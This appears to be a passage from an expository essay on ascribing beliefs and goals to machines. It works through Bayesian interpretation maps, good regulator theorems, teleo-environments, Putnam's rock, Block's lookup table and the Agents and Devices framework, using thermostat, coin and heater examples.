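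Most of these methods also assume that the agent updates its beliefs perfectly given its assumptions. *Frugal inference for control* studies agents that face a penalty proportional to how much information their beliefs carry about the world, in addition to the usual penalties for missing a target and making an effort. Such an agent may do best with rather vague beliefs. A scheduler that keeps acting on old information may therefore be wrong about how quickly things change, or it may be right but the effort of checking more often would outweigh the benefit.

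## Testing an ascription by how the beliefs change

An observer who can see a machine's states can test an ascription without relying on the machine's choices. She can assign a belief to each state, as McCarthy did for the thermostat, and check whether the beliefs change sensibly as the machine runs. McCarthy wanted them to change reasonably but gave no formula for this. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives one for beliefs that come in degrees.

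### The consistency condition

The observer chooses a hidden variable, something about the world that the machine can't sense directly, such as the bias of a coin. An interpretation map assigns each of the machine's states a probability distribution over the variable's possible values. The observer also ascribes to the machine a model of how the variable affects its inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine changes state, the assigned distribution changes according to Bayes' rule. This rule multiplies the probability of each value by the probability of the latest input given that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

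Suppose that the hidden variable never changes, and that there are finitely many states, inputs and values. If the machine can move from state s to state s′ on input u, then for every value h:

ψ(h|s) × φ(u|h) = P(u|s) × ψ(h|s′)

Under the interpretation map ψ, the machine gives the value h of the hidden variable probability ψ(h|s) before the input u and ψ(h|s′) after it. Under the ascribed model φ, the input has probability φ(u|h) given h. The probability that the machine gave the input in advance, P(u|s), is the sum of ψ(h|s) × φ(u|h) over all values of h. Dividing both sides of the equation by P(u|s) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form.

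A hidden variable such as the temperature of a room does change, so the model has to cover that too. Let κ(h′,u|h) be the probability that the variable goes from h to h′ and produces input u. The condition then becomes:

Σ_h ψ(h|s) × κ(h′,u|h) = P(u|s) × ψ(h′|s′)

These conditions apply to single transitions, and Virgo and colleagues proved that checking those is enough for a deterministic machine, in which the current state and input determine the next state. If every transition passes, the machine's beliefs after a long series of inputs are those an ideal reasoner would reach by considering the whole series together. This helps with programs that have too many states to list, because an observer who can write the transitions and the interpretation map as formulas can check every transition at once.

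### A machine that counts and a machine that subtracts

One of the machines in the paper counts two kinds of input, which we can call 1 and 0. Its state is a pair of numbers (i, j). It starts at (1, 1), adds one to i whenever it receives a 1, and adds one to j whenever it receives a 0. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin, where the bias h is the probability of a 1. In state (i, j) she ascribes to it a distribution whose density at h is proportional to:

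h^(i−1) × (1−h)^(j−1)

In the starting state this density is the same for every h, so the machine begins with a uniform prior. If a 1 arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h, because h is the probability of a 1. This raises the first exponent from i−1 to i, which gives the density that the observer ascribed to state (i+1, j), the state the machine moves to. The same argument works for a 0, so this short calculation covers all of the infinitely many states.

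The mean of this distribution is i/(i+j). If the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, the machine goes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), then (3, 1), then (3, 2), and its estimate of the bias goes from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.75, then 0.6.

Statisticians have long used pairs of counters like this because two numbers are easier to update than a whole curve. They normally choose the distributions and then write the program. Virgo and colleagues instead started with a machine and asked which distributions would fit it.

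Another of their machines stores only the difference d between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. An observer can interpret it as deciding which of two coins is producing its inputs. Suppose that one coin has a bias of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and that the machine considers them equally likely when d is 0. Each 1 is four times as likely with the first coin, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4^d to 1, and the machine's belief that it has the first coin is:

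4^d / (1 + 4^d)

Another observer could say that the biases are 0.9 and 0.1. Each 1 then multiplies the odds by 9, and the belief in the first coin is 9^d/(1 + 9^d). Both interpretations are consistent.

| d | Belief in 0.8 over 0.2 | Belief in 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The observers disagree about what the machine expects. At d = 1, the first observer says it gives another 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the second says 0.82. The machine never outputs or acts on a prediction, so its behavior can't show which observer is right. Virgo and colleagues accepted that a machine's internal workings often can't determine which interpretation is correct, but they left open whether something outside the machine could, such as its designer's intention. They called a machine paired with one interpretation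 a "reasoner", so the same machine can be several reasoners.

We can also ascribe the difference machine's beliefs to the counting machine, because i and j determine i − j. After the inputs 1, 1 and 0, one observer may therefore say that the counting machine estimates the bias at 0.6, and another may say that it is 80% sure the bias is 0.8.

The beliefs ascribed by a consistent interpretation can also be badly wrong about the world. If a coin gives sixty 1s and forty 0s, d is 20, and a difference machine choosing between 0.8 and 0.2 is certain, to within about one part in a trillion, that the bias is 0.8. It has reasoned correctly from the false assumption that no other bias is possible. Likewise, if the inputs alternate between 1 and 0, the counting machine becomes more and more confident that it is watching a fair coin, and never detects the pattern. The condition compares the machine's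 beliefs only with each other and with the ascribed model. This makes it useful for describing a program moved to an unfamiliar setting, where the program may keep drawing inferences that are no longer correct.

### What the condition rules out

Many interpretations fail this test. When the difference machine receives a 1 and then a 0, it returns to the state it started in, so its beliefs must return to what they were. With biases of 0.8 and 0.3, that pair of inputs has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for one coin and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the other, so it is evidence for the second coin. The machine cannot retain that evidence, so no observer can consistently interpret it as choosing between those two coins. For such an interpretation to be consistent, two different biases strictly between 0 and 1 must add up to 1.

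Another simple test doesn't depend on the model. The left side of the condition refers to the present state only through its beliefs, so if two states have the same beliefs, the same input must take them to states whose beliefs also match, provided the machine considered the input possible. Suppose an observer ascribes "too cold" to states A and C of McCarthy's thermostat, and "too hot" to B and D. A middle reading takes A to B but leaves C where it is. On the same evidence, the thermostat would go from "too cold" to "too hot" in one case and stay at "too cold" in the other.

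McCarthy's column satisfies the condition if the observer adds a model in which each reading reveals the state of the room. The rival column that follows the furnace also satisfies it, with a model in which a middle reading means that nothing has changed since the last high or low one. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer either column. It even allows the column with "too hot" and "too cold" swapped, because the observer could add a model in which hot rooms produce low readings. We reject the swapped column because we know how thermometers work, which is a fact about the thermostat's connection to the room and not about its transitions.

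At the other extreme are machines that can go from any state to any state on any input. These admit only trivial maps, in which the beliefs are the same in every state. To see why, take any state s and an input u that the machine considers possible there. There must be at least one, because the probabilities of the inputs add up to 1. Rearranging the condition gives:

ψ(h|s′) = ψ(h|s) × φ(u|h) / P(u|s)

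The right side does not mention s′, yet s′ could be any state at all. Every state must therefore have the same beliefs.

The condition depends only on whether each transition can happen, not on how likely it is, so it is very sensitive to noise. If radiation could occasionally flip any combination of bits in a program's memory, then on a strict reading the program could never change its beliefs about anything, even if the chance of such a flip was less than one in a billion. An engineer would reasonably treat those flips as faults and apply the condition to the program as its designer intended it to run. Virgo and colleagues expected that similar conditions could describe approximate reasoning, but their theorem covers only exact agreement with Bayes' rule.

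### Inputs the machine considered impossible

If a machine gave an input no chance of occurring, P(u|s) is zero, so both sides of the condition are zero whatever the machine believes next. Virgo and colleagues call such inputs "subjectively impossible" and compare this result to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

They illustrated this with a machine that has three states. In one state it is undecided between two hypotheses, and in each of the other two it is certain of a different one. In the model ascribed to the machine, the first hypothesis always produces input 1 and the second always produces input 2. When the machine is undecided, either input makes it certain of the corresponding hypothesis. If it is certain of the first hypothesis and receives input 2, the interpretation is still consistent whichever state it goes to, even if it goes there at random.

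This freedom lets observers save bad interpretations. The thermostat column that failed above, with "too cold" for A and C and "too hot" for B and D, will pass if the observer adds that the thermostat considers middle readings impossible. The condition then applies only to low readings, which always lead to A, and high readings, which always lead to D, and these transitions satisfy it. In a well-heated house, most of the readings such a thermostat received would be ones it considered impossible. Virgo and colleagues suggested several stricter versions, including one that leaves the machine's beliefs undefined after an impossible input and one that allows only models in which no input is impossible. The second would exclude the thermostat column again, and seems the safer choice for using the method to find faults.

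### An ideal believer for comparison

Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, described a more general way to think about these maps. From any process with a hidden state, one can construct an ideal machine whose states are themselves beliefs about the process, and whose transitions follow Bayes' rule. For the two coins, the ideal machine's state is a number p between 0 and 1, its probability that the coin is the one with a bias of 0.8. An input of 1 takes it from p to:

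0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1−p))

An interpretation map translates a real machine's states into states of the ideal one. The observer gets the same result whether she lets the real machine move and then translates, or translates first and then lets the ideal machine move. For example, an input of 1 takes the difference machine from d = 1 to d = 2, which translates to 0.94. Translating d = 1 first gives 0.8, and the same input takes the ideal machine from 0.8 to 0.94.

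The real machine usually needs far fewer states than the ideal one. Virgo's main example is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track things like a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. It stores only an estimate and the estimate's variance, a measure of uncertainty. If a filter estimates an unchanging temperature at 20° with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 4 reads 22°, the new estimate is 21° with a variance of 2. These two numbers determine a bell curve, and the new curve is the one Bayes' rule gives. Kalman derived the filter to minimize errors, so a designer could build one without thinking of it as having beliefs, and describing it as having them would fit just as well.

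The ideal machine is also an instance of a standard construction in automata theory. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and computer scientists make it deterministic by tracking the whole set of states it could be in. The same construction works with probabilities, but its usual form only averages over the possibilities and ignores the machine's earlier outputs. If one of the two coins is chosen at random, this version puts the probability of a 1 at 0.5 on every toss, however many 1s have already appeared. Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, proved that the general construction yields Bayes' rule if it treats each output and the next state as a pair. After a single 1, the probability of a 1 on the next toss then rises to 0.68. This notion of belief then looks less like a special invention for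 talking about minds, since it follows from a method that computer scientists already use to simplify automata.

### Whether success requires a model

The machines so far only receive inputs, but a thermostat also acts on the room, and we can ask whether its success shows that it has beliefs about the room. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to imply that it does. The paper considers a regulator that responds to events in a system, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, making them as predictable as possible.

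Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways, with different outcomes. Conant and Ashby showed that it is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by using one response more and the other less. All the responses an optimal regulator makes to a given event must therefore produce the same outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby called this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's events.

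This is a weak sense of "model", and Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators could be just as good without being models even in this sense. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as a good regulator, an example given in the LessWrong post *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. In the comments, readers argued about whether the theorem applies to ordinary thermostats at all, since these sense the room temperature they control and not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby thought it did, though they considered such regulators primitive because the temperature has to go wrong before they can respond.

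Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different theorem that covers every successful regulator, with success defined by the observer. Their machine acts on its environment, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the machine then changes state. All of this is deterministic. The observer chooses a "good set" G, containing every combination of machine state s and environment state w that she counts as success. The machine is a good regulator if she can find a set R of such combinations with three properties: R is not empty, it lies entirely within G, and the machine and environment never leave it once they are in it. They called R a regulating set. The beliefs can then be read off from it:

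ψ(s) = {w : (s,w) is in R}

When the machine is in state s, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with s. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. Rosenschein used similar sets to define knowledge, but here the observer considers only the combinations in R.

The test for whether the beliefs change consistently starts with every environment state that the machine considers possible. Given the machine's action, each would turn into a new state and produce a reading. The machine's new belief must include every new state that matches the actual reading. It may include others too, so a machine is allowed to forget.

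The proof is short because this condition and the definition of R are equivalent. Since the machine and environment never leave R, any environment state that R pairs with the machine's present state must turn into one that R pairs with the machine's next state. In terms of beliefs, whatever the machine considered possible must turn into something it still considers possible, unless the reading has ruled it out. Because R lies within G, everything the machine considers possible counts as success, so it believes that its goal is being met. Conversely, beliefs with these properties give the observer a regulating set.

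The goal need not concern the environment. If an animal's goal is to keep its own temperature steady, the good set is defined only by the animal's states. Under the theorem, the animal still has beliefs about its surroundings, because they affect whether its temperature stays steady.

### A heater with one bit of memory

Suppose a room gains one degree per step when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. After each step the heater reads the new temperature. It switches on at 19° or below, switches off at 21° or above, and stays on or off as it was at 20°. The owner wants the room to stay between 18° and 22°.

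One observer says that "on" means the room is at 18° to 20° and "off" means it is at 20° to 22°. This gives six combinations, and the table shows where each leads.

| Setting and temperature | New temperature | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| on, 18° | 19° | on |
| on, 19° | 20° | on |
| on, 20° | 21° | off |
| off, 20° | 19° | on |
| off, 21° | 20° | off |
| off, 22° | 21° | off |

Every result is one of the six combinations, so the interpretation is consistent. Another observer says that "on" means 19° or 20° and "off" means 20° or 21°. This leaves the four middle rows of the table. They form a closed loop, with the temperature going from 19° to 20° to 21° to 20° and back to 19°, so her interpretation is consistent too.

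The heater forgets much under either interpretation. If it is on and reads 19°, an ideal reasoner would know the exact temperature, but the first observer still ascribes to it only the belief that the room is between 18° and 20°. The heater has one bit of memory, so it can't retain the exact reading. If the condition did not allow forgetting, both interpretations would fail.

The beliefs the second observer ascribes to the heater are more informative but easier to falsify. If the room starts at 18° with the heater on, the heater wrongly believes that the temperature is 19° or 20°. It therefore expects to read 20° or 21° next, but it reads 19°, which it had considered impossible. After that its belief is true, whereas the first observer's ascription is true from the start.

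A more natural reading of "on", that the room is too cold (19° or below), is inconsistent. When the room warms from 19° to 20°, the heater stays on, so the belief becomes false even though the heater has just read the temperature correctly. To meet the condition, "on" has to include 20°. The condition therefore corrects an ascription that most people would make without thinking.

The theorem does not specify which regulating set an observer should use. The largest one here pairs "on" with 18° to 21° and "off" with 19° to 22°, and the beliefs would be even vaguer if the owner tolerated a wider range of temperatures. According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer has to choose where the machine ends and its environment begins, what the machine is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing that. The environment need not be the actual one. If the same heater would also keep a fish tank between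 18° and 22°, an observer could ascribe beliefs about a fish tank to it while it hangs on a living-room wall.

The definition of success is also strict in requiring a regulating set to hold forever. If a cold night could cool the room by three degrees in one step, the heater would have no regulating set between 18° and 22°, so it would have no beliefs under the theorem, even though it might work well for months. We need a different method to ascribe beliefs to systems that pursue success but don't always achieve it.

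### The doorstop and the timer

A doorstop is a good regulator too. Its purpose is to keep a door open, and it succeeds as long as nobody pushes too hard. By the theorem it must have a model of its environment, so Virgo and colleagues worked out what its beliefs would be. A doorstop has only one state, which R pairs with every environment state in which the door stays open. The doorstop therefore always believes that the environment is in one of those states. This belief is consistent because an environment that starts in one of them remains in one of them.

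The description of those environment states could be very complicated, involving the wind, the hinges and the people in the hall, but the doorstop's belief never varies. Virgo and colleagues called the interpretation trivial and did not recommend taking it seriously. They contrasted the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose success depends on how her state changes with what she finds out. The heater falls between the two. As the doorstop shows, it means little to say that every good regulator "has a model". Under McCarthy's rule of economy, the doorstop would have no beliefs, like his stone. Virgo and colleagues did not offer a measure of how far a model is from trivial.

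Engineers have a stronger claim of this kind, called the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever produces them. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives oscillators built into controllers as one practical use of it, since an oscillator can reproduce a disturbance that repeats at a fixed frequency. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind one version of it:

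1. The environment disturbs a "plant", such as a greenhouse. The controller observes the plant and acts on it, and neither of them affects the environment.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller changes state without regard to what it observes.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

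Under these assumptions, the controller's state is a function of the environment's state, and the two change in step. Baltieri and colleagues used this function in reverse to ascribe beliefs to the controller. In each of its states, the controller believes that the environment is in one of the states that the function maps to that state. They proved that these beliefs satisfy a version of the consistency condition that uses possibilities instead of probabilities.

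A heating controller in a greenhouse that loses heat the same way every night might settle into running from a 24-hour timer. The environment's state is the hour and the day of the week. When the timer is at 3, the controller believes it is three o'clock on some day of the week. An hour later, it believes it is four o'clock on some day of the week. The controller ignores its observations, and its beliefs never overlap, since no moment is both three o'clock and four o'clock. Baltieri and colleagues showed that beliefs derived in this way always have both features.

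They are consistent only because the ascribed model is simpler than the real environment. In the model, three o'clock on Monday might be followed by four o'clock on any day, so even a controller that observed it was Monday would have no reason to believe it was still Monday an hour later. If the model were the true calendar, the controller would have to remember the day, and the timer has nowhere to store it.

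Baltieri and colleagues found the fourth assumption hard to justify, and pointed out that many good controllers violate the third. A controller that has to hold a noisy process within some margin of error must keep responding to what it observes. The one-bit heater also violates the third assumption, since when it is on, only the next reading determines whether it stays on. Its beliefs also overlap, because the room can be at 20° with the heater on or off. The heater therefore has no model of the room under the internal model principle, but has several under the later theorem.

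## Ascribing beliefs and goals together, and telling useful ascriptions from empty ones

Under the regulator theorem, an observer can ascribe beliefs only to machines that never fail, but the observer may want to say that a program that sometimes misses its goal still chose well, given its beliefs. Biehl and Virgo gave a test for this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). A POMDP, the kind of problem Baker's model student faced, has a hidden state, actions that may change it, sensor readings that give some evidence about it, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action.

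### Outputs as the best actions

To interpret a machine in this way, the observer chooses a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which gives each machine state s a belief about the hidden state. Two conditions must hold. The beliefs have to change by Bayes' rule, allowing for the effects of the machine's own actions. The machine's output must also be the best action for its belief. If π*(b) is the action that an ideal solver would take with belief b, and ω(s) is the machine's output in state s, then for every state:

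ω(s) = π*(ψ(s))

The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The machine never senses the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

The difference machine from the last section illustrates this if we give it an output. Suppose at each step it either bets that it has the first coin or passes. A correct bet wins one unit, a wrong one loses x units, and the machine never learns the result. It should bet when it thinks the odds in favour of the first coin are better than x to 1. Suppose it actually bets whenever d, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, is at least 1. If the coins have biases of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 1 to 1 at d = 0 and 4 to 1 at d = 1, so its bets are optimal if x is between 1 and 4. If the biases are 0.9 and 0.1, the odds at d = 1 are 9 to 1, so x can be anything between 1 and 9.

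When the machine had no output, an observer could not use its behavior to decide between these two interpretations. Now that it has output, an observer who knows that x is 5 can reject the first. An observer who does not know x still can't choose, for the same reason that the weather station's bets fitted two accounts of what it believed and wanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about language models. People can infer a dog's beliefs about unattended food because they know it wants food, but they are unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything.

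Biehl and Virgo's test is whether an interpretation is consistent with the machine's workings, which the observer has to know in detail, whereas Dennett's is whether the interpretation helps anyone predict the machine. The machine's actions need to be best only according to the model ascribed to it, so they may be terrible in the real world. An observer can even ascribe to a machine with no outputs a model in which the machine's internal states influence events, like a gambler who thinks that his hopes affect the roulette wheel.

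### An imagined world with a success signal

An observer who can't see a machine's states can start from its policy instead. In McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), a policy can depend on the system's earlier actions as well as its inputs, and it can involve chance. After every step, the rest of the system's behaviour is also a policy.

One approach matches policies with "teleo-environments", which are imagined worlds that receive the system's actions and return sensor readings. At each step, a teleo-environment also produces a signal meaning "success" or "no success", which the system cannot see. The system's goal is for success to happen at least once. An observer may ascribe a teleo-environment to a system whenever the system's policy is optimal for it, meaning no other policy has a higher probability of success.

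A single ascription of this kind covers both beliefs and goals. The system believes that the world responds to actions the way the imagined world does, and the success signal defines its goals. The imagined world need not resemble the real one.

McGregor and colleagues describe a case where these ascribed beliefs change in an unexpected way. An agent has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step and entering environment X, where only action A brings another success. Otherwise it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. The agent can't tell which environment it is in.

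Suppose a backup program has a main disk and a standby disk, and the standby switches on only if the main disk is broken. The program sends a file to the main disk, which works with probability 0.9, and gets no reply. Its goal is for at least one copy to exist, and it can send the file once more, to either disk. If it uses the main disk again, its chance of success is still 0.9, because the second attempt works only if the first did. If it uses the standby, its chance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. It should therefore use the standby, even though the main disk is probably working.

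### Why the ascribed belief assumes failure

After the first attempt, the program has no new evidence. Under ordinary Bayesian updating it would still give the main disk a probability of 0.9 of working. But a program that believed this and wanted to store a file from then on would choose the main disk. The observer needs a different rule for updating the ascription, and she can derive one from the probability of success. If π is the policy and ε the teleo-environment, then:

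S(π,ε) = Σ [P(a, s, success) + P(a, s, no success) × S(π′,ε′)]

The sum covers every possible action a and sensor reading s on the first step. π′ is the rest of the policy after a and s, and ε′ is what the teleo-environment becomes after a and s without a success. The sum has no term for what happens after a success, because one success is enough.

If π is optimal for ε, then the remaining policy π′ is optimal for ε′ after any a and s that could have occurred without success. Otherwise, some other policy would do better in ε′. A policy that copied π but switched to this better one after a and s would increase one term in the sum and leave the rest unchanged. It would therefore do better than π in ε, which is impossible if π is optimal.

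The observer can therefore keep her ascription up to date by conditioning it on what the system did, what it sensed, and the fact that it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". In engineering, filtering means updating beliefs step by step about something that may be changing. Here it is value-laden because the result depends on the goal. The updated ascription is always permissible, though usually many others would also fit.

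By this rule, the backup program believes after its first attempt that the main disk is broken. This belief predicts what the program does next, but ascribing it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the program's evidence supported. A person in the same position would say that the main disk is probably fine, but that if it is, there is nothing left to do, so she may as well act as if it were broken.

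McGregor and colleagues also found an ascription that fits what this person would say. The observer changes the imagined world so that the signal never appears again after the first success, and everything else stays the same. This doesn't change any policy's chance of at least one success, so the same policies are optimal, and ordinary Bayesian updating now works. The program believes with probability 0.9 that the main disk works, and attaches no value to a second copy. Sending the file to the main disk again would achieve nothing, while sending it to the standby has a 0.1 chance of producing the first copy. This seems the better ascription for most purposes, because the belief follows the evidence and the goal explains the surprising choice.

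### A driver who cannot remember

The derivation assumed that a system could follow one policy in general and switch to another after a particular a and s. A system with too little memory may be unable to do this. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory.

A driver is on a motorway with endless identical exits and has to take the second one. He has no memory, so he can't tell whether he has already passed an exit, and must continue with the same probability c at each exit. He succeeds if he continues once and then exits, which has probability c(1 − c). This is greatest when c is ½, which gives him a ¼ chance of success. If he always continued or always exited, he would never succeed.

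Suppose he passes the first exit. By the update rule, the observer should now ascribe to him a world in which he has to take the next exit. But his policy is not optimal there, even among forgetful drivers. A forgetful driver who continued past each exit with probability 0.1 would take the next exit 90% of the time, while this driver takes it only half the time. He would have to behave differently at each exit to do well at both, which he can't do without memory. So although the original ascription fitted him at the start, the observer can't use this rule to update it.

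The rule also fails without random choices like the driver's, so they are not the cause. McGregor and colleagues constructed another example of this, in which the best policy for a machine with a fixed number of memory states involves no randomness. Most ordinary programs forget things, as the car park counter does, so an observer who uses this rule to update the beliefs she ascribes to a program can't assume that the updated beliefs will fit it.

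### Every deterministic policy is the best one for something

McGregor and colleagues proved that for every deterministic policy (one with no randomness), there is a teleo-environment in which it is the only optimal policy. Their proof constructs an imagined world that sends the system random sensor readings and checks its actions. As long as the system does exactly what the policy specifies, each step brings success with probability ¾. If it ever does anything else, success is impossible from then on.

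A system that follows the policy has a (¼)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after n steps, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing from the required actions before the first success, and therefore of never succeeding.

Policies that use randomness can't be uniquely optimal in this way. Such a policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. (The forgetful driver's policy is uniquely optimal only among policies that need no memory.) But random policies still have ascriptions, because in a world where success is impossible, every policy has a success probability of zero and is therefore optimal.

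Optimality alone therefore does not pick out a special class of agents. A thermostat with its connections reversed heats hot rooms and leaves cold ones unheated. An observer can still say that it believes it has no chance of success unless it heats hot rooms, and that it acts perfectly given this belief. McGregor and colleagues suspected that ascribing such a belief would rarely, if ever, help explain a real system. They acknowledged that their framework cannot rank ascriptions from better to worse.

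These empty ascriptions are harder to detect than the doorstop's, which was recognizably empty because the belief never varied. In the constructed world, the beliefs can change after every reading, because the system's next required action changes, and they follow the update rule exactly.

### A rock and a lookup table

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, such as McCarthy's thermostat.

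His argument starts, roughly, from the premise that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings are always affecting it slightly. Suppose that over five moments a thermostat goes through the states A, B, D, C and A, and a rock goes through physical states r₁ to r₅. We can define "state A" for the rock as being in r₁ or r₅, "state B" as r₂, "state D" as r₃ and "state C" as r₄. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the thermostat, and each of its states causes the next. If an observer's column of beliefs applies to anything in those states, the rock has believed in turn that the room was too cold, OK, too hot, OK and too cold again.

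The usual reply is that these definitions cover only what actually happened. The thermostat would have returned to A if it had received a low reading in state B, but the definitions don't imply that the rock would have done anything similar. David Chalmers argued in 1996 that an object implements an automaton only if it would make the right transition from every state on every input. He found that an object containing little more than a clock and a dial could still meet this condition for an automaton without inputs. He therefore required complex states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. Putnam had accepted that inputs and outputs restrict his argument, because the object must at least behave as the automaton does.

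The methods described here already include most of this reply. The consistency condition applies to every possible transition, and a policy covers every sequence of inputs. A rock does nothing no matter what happens to it, so it doesn't have the thermostat's policy. But by McGregor's theorem, an observer can still ascribe to the rock the goal of doing nothing.

Ned Block's lookup table raises a different difficulty, because it behaves correctly in every situation it covers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and storing them all in a machine. Whenever someone types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence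 of its own.

Any method based only on policies must ascribe the same beliefs to this machine as to a person who would say the same things. Looking at the machine's states doesn't help much either. It is in a different state after each possible conversation, so an observer can choose any hidden variable and any model, and assign each state whatever belief Bayes' rule would produce from that conversation. All of these interpretations satisfy the consistency condition, which makes the machine too easy to interpret.

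Many people have replied that the table could not exist. If the person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that the machine only had to be conceivable. That may be enough for his claim about what intelligence is, but an engineer needs only a method that works on real programs. A real program that copes with so many situations has to produce its responses from something more compact than a table, which makes it worth asking what the program believes.

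Small lookup tables are common, however. Many chess programs begin a game by reading moves from a stored list of openings. A spectator might say that such a program believes in controlling the centre, and would predict its moves well until the list ended, but its later play might show no such preference. Block's machine would likewise have no stored replies after the first hour of conversation.

### Economy, new situations and limited resources

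One reason to reject the ascription constructed in McGregor's proof is that it is always longer than a plain description of what the system does. To write it down, an observer has to describe the whole policy and then add a rule about success. By contrast, "it keeps the room between 18° and 22°" is short and covers many kinds of heater.

For this purpose the observer has to measure the length of an ascription, as Dennett did with real patterns, and not just count beliefs as McCarthy did. Length depends on the language, since an ascription can be very short in a language that has a word for it. Translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed amount to any description, so the choice of language matters little for a complicated program, but it can easily change the result for a thermostat.

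A second remedy is to check whether the ascription predicts behaviour in new situations. McGregor's imagined world, constructed from a record of 1,000 actions, gives an observer no reason to expect any particular action next, whereas an ordinary goal does. She can test an ascription by basing it on only part of the record and checking whether it predicts the rest.

Several goals may pass such a test but lead to different behavior when conditions change. If a cleaning robot always returns to a dock that stands under a lamp, it may be heading for the dock or for the light, and an observer can't tell which unless someone moves the lamp. The LessWrong post *discovering agents*, about work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses changes of this kind to define an agent as a system whose policy would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. If someone replaced a heater with a device that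 cools the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The classification therefore depends on how much of the device's history the observer includes.

McGregor and colleagues suspected that considering limited resources might be the best way to rank ascriptions. A system with little memory or time makes particular mistakes and is slower at some tasks than others. An ascription that accounts for these has to explain more than the system's final actions. For example, a delay in putting out the plates could reveal that the kitchen robot had stored the square of the number of biscuits. But the update rule fails when memory is limited, as in the example of the forgetful driver,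 and McGregor and colleagues had only begun to study such limits. The theorem about unique optimality also still holds if the limited class includes every deterministic policy.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the choice between useful and empty ascriptions as a calculation. An observer compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: a "device" explanation, in which a rule links inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" explanation, in which the system has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer first gives each explanation a probability of one half, then applies Bayes' rule to the record of behaviour.

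They introduced the idea with three of Dennett's examples. If someone says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, they still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, included a neural network that could choose strong moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

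The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chose its next move based on its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, this gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons, and usually but not always took a best step towards it. Each explanation averaged over all its possible rules or goals, and over how often the triangle might make mistakes.

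The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower score means a better fit.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
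| Headed for the magenta balloon, then went to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

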